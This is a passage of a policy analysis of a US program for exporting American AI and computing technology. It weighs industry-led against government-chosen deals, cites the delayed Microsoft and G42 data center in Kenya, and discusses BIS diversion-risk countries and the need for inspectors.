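People in Washington also disagree about what the export program is for. Winter-Levy and Tawil's call for economic statecraft matters for enforcement too, because a company that doesn't need the government's help can leave the program if the terms become too strict. Strict terms are realistic only in deals where federal support makes a real difference to the buyer.

Supporters of an industry-led program can reply that companies know better than officials where the demand is. IFP cites a one-gigawatt data center in Kenya that Microsoft and G42 announced in 2024 with strong backing from both governments. Construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because there weren't enough customers. A government that chose projects for strategic reasons could end up supporting more projects with too few customers.

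The administration presents promotion and control as compatible. When it released the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the United States was committed to the worldwide adoption of American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes" while protecting national security. That is reasonable as a principle, but it doesn't help an official decide whether to insist on a strict inspection clause that might lose a large sale to Malaysia.

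IFP proposes concentrating support on countries where American and Chinese companies are competing for influence, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. Brazil and Indonesia are also on BIS's list of five countries with a higher risk of diversion. The program's most strategically important sales would therefore often be in places that need the most inspectors.
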